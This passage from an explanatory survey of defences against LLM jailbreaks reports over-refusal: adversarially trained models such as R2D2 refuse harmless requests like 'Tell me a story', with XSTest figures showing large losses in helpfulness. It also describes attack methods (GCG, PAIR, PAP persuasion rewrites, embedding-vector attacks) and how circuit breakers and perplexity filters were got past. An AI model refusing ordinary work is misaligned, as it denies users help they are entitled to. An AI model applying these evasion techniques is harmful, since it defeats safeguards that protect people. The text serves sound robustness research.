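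The embedding attacks were essential to these gains. When the researchers trained Google's Gemma the same way but without δ, it became no more robust. A single gradient step per attack worked about as well as ten, which would further reduce the compute needed for training.

### The cost to ordinary use

Adversarial training can teach a model to recognise the style of the training requests. Many harmful requests in the standard datasets are blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused the harmless command "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Their own models were also somewhat sensitive to wording. Changing the style of a harmful request could also affect whether a model refuses it.

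A model can refuse nearly everything in a conversation and still score well on common tests of knowledge, because researchers usually run those tests without the formatting markers used in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues recommend measuring safety and usefulness under the same conditions, and they wrote 40 harmless commands to check for this failure.

### Does robustness to vectors carry over to text?

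Every text is a sequence of embedding vectors, so a model that refused for every possible sequence of vectors would also refuse for every text. Training covers only a small part of the embedding space. Suppose the embedding of "leek" is 1, the embedding of another word for the vegetable is 1.5, and the perturbation δ used in training is at most 0.1. Training then covers the points from 0.9 to 1.1, which excludes the other word. The model might generalise to that word, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

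Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between their models' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models, so the exact figure is not very reliable. *MixAT* (2025) provides stronger evidence by comparing several types of adversarial training on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. One of its tests uses PAP, a set of persuasion strategies for rewriting requests.

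| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| PAP rewrites only | 55% | 15% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74% |

The fourth column of results counts a request as a success if any of the attacks worked on it, including several not shown here. Attacks can succeed on different requests, so two attacks that each succeed on 10% of requests could together succeed on 20%. The last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

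Robustness to perturbed embeddings also protected well against GCG, whose success rate fell from 85% to 5%, but much less against rewritten requests. Training on rewrites alone stopped nearly all PAP prompts but left GCG's success rate at 55%.

MixAT combines the two by often replacing the original request with a PAP rewrite and then perturbing the rewrite's embeddings, so that training covers the embeddings near each of several wordings. A simpler version alternates between PAP rewrites and perturbed original requests. At least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests to the model trained with the simpler version, compared with 15% for MixAT. These percentages fit a test of 40 requests, in which case the difference is three requests and could be chance. MixAT's advantage over CAT is far larger. Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT's training reduced its 15% to 7.5%, but made training eight times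 as expensive.

MixAT training made Meta's Llama 3 8B substantially less useful for ordinary use. It answered 40% of the XSTest requests after training, down from 98%. Its score on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points, so a knowledge test alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

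Newer attacks have also found wordings that this training did not cover, including the prompts that Lüdke and colleagues sampled from a diffusion model.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. This also takes little compute, and it lets the attack change what the model has computed from the prompt as well as the prompt itself.

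*MixAT* reports widely varying results for different versions of LAT. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to a published LAT version of Llama 3, compared with 82.5% for CAT and 90% for the original model. For a LAT version of Zephyr that the researchers trained themselves, the figure was 97.5%, hardly better than with no defence. Another version lowered it to 52.5%, but the model's MMLU score fell from 56.2 to 22.9, below the 25 expected from guessing. The settings for these two versions may not have suited Zephyr, so the results are weak evidence against LAT in general.

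*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes circuit breakers, a defense that can be trained without finding attacks. Training changes the activations that accompany harmful text while keeping those for ordinary text and refusals close to the original. For example, if the original activation for part of a harmful reply is (1, 0), training might move it to (0, 1). The cosine between the two is 0, so later layers no longer receive the signal needed to continue the reply. The activations also often became much larger, which makes it possible to detect when the circuit breaker has taken effect.

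In a test, the developers stopped preserving the activations for refusals. The model became more robust but less capable, a trade-off similar to the one in adversarial training.

Circuit breakers act on the harmful reply, so in principle they should work whatever the prompt. The original tests suggested they resisted even attacks that could feed the model arbitrary input vectors. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to such an attack and succeeded on every request.

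Schwinn acknowledges that this result may not apply to text attacks, which must also overcome the discretisation gap. But the result disproves the stronger claim about vectors, and Geisler and colleagues' better objective later weakened the case for robustness to text attacks too.

### Using the same sampler to repair a reply

Defenders can also use Langevin dynamics, as Yuan and colleagues do to make a model's replies safer. The method revises all the tokens together, so it can in principle correct a bad opening that a left-to-right model would tend to continue.

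Results on AdvBench show why choosing among ordinary samples may not be enough. A Llama model with one billion parameters gave harmful replies to 66% of the requests. Picking the best of 8 replies reduced this to 49%, and picking the best of 64 reduced it only to 44%. The Langevin method reduced harmful replies by up to 78% relative to the next-best method across the models tested.

The requests contained no adversarial text, so the results are evidence about making weak models safer, not about resisting jailbreaks. A safety-trained version of the same small model gave harmful replies to less than 1% of the requests. The method also must compute gradients through two models many times for each reply, which would require a lot of computation in a busy chat service.

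### Testing a defence against attacks adapted to it

A defence can appear strong because the attack used to test it was designed for something else. A fair test lets the attacker know how the defence works and change the attack accordingly. Even then, the attack's success rate is a lower limit, since a better attack might succeed more often.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* recounts how some filters for adversarial images seemed to work only because they stalled the attacker's optimiser. For example, if a defence rounds the loss to the nearest whole number, the gradient of the rounded loss is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent stops, but the inputs with low loss still exist. An attacker could find them by replacing the rounded loss with a smooth one.

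The same paper tested perplexity filters against an adapted attack, GCG with a fluency penalty, which mostly failed. The researchers concluded that text might be easier to defend than images, but warned that stronger optimisers could change this. Later that year, AutoDAN-Zhu got past such filters. The earlier test had been adapted to the defence, but it did not reveal the weakness because GCG was too poor at finding fluent text.

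Boreiko and colleagues observe that attacks are now expected to use low-perplexity prompts. Perplexity filters have therefore made attacks harder to design without making models secure. The filters may still be worthwhile, because attackers have limited time and money. *Baseline Defenses* proposes limiting how many times attackers may run the model, and argues that a defence is useful if it greatly increases the number of runs an attack needs.

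Even a well-known attack can give very different results in different hands. The table compares two tests of PAIR on Zephyr models.

| Training | Tested by Xhonneux and colleagues | Tested in *MixAT* |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 40% | 7.5% |
| CAT | 10% | 42.5% |

The ranking reverses. A second CAT model, trained by the *MixAT* researchers, did even worse, at 55%. With 40 requests per test, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 points. PAIR uses a language model to write its prompts, so its strength can depend on which model it uses and how many attempts it gets. A comparison of defences is more convincing when it includes several attacks, reports the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, and checks that the defended model still answers harmless questions.

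### Open weights and deployed systems

White-box methods apply most directly to open-weight models. Users of these models can also leave out the developer's system prompt and filters, so the only remaining protection is in the weights. Attacks that use free vectors are realistic here because anyone running the model can feed it embeddings directly.

A person with a model's weights may not need an adversarial prompt, because they could remove the safety training by fine-tuning, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* points out. Resistance to gradient search is therefore not enough to make an open model safe against a determined user. The search is still useful for finding weaknesses before release and for testing products that run an open model behind their own filters.

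Outsiders cannot compute gradients on a closed model, and prompts made on open models often transfer poorly. Attackers must also get past any other safeguards the provider has added. FAR.AI's 2026 tests of four leading models showed that the strength of these systems varies widely. Such tests measure the whole system from outside, so they cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of other safeguards.

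The developer of a closed model has its weights, so it can run white-box attacks that outsiders cannot. It can also train the model on perturbed embeddings without turning them into text.
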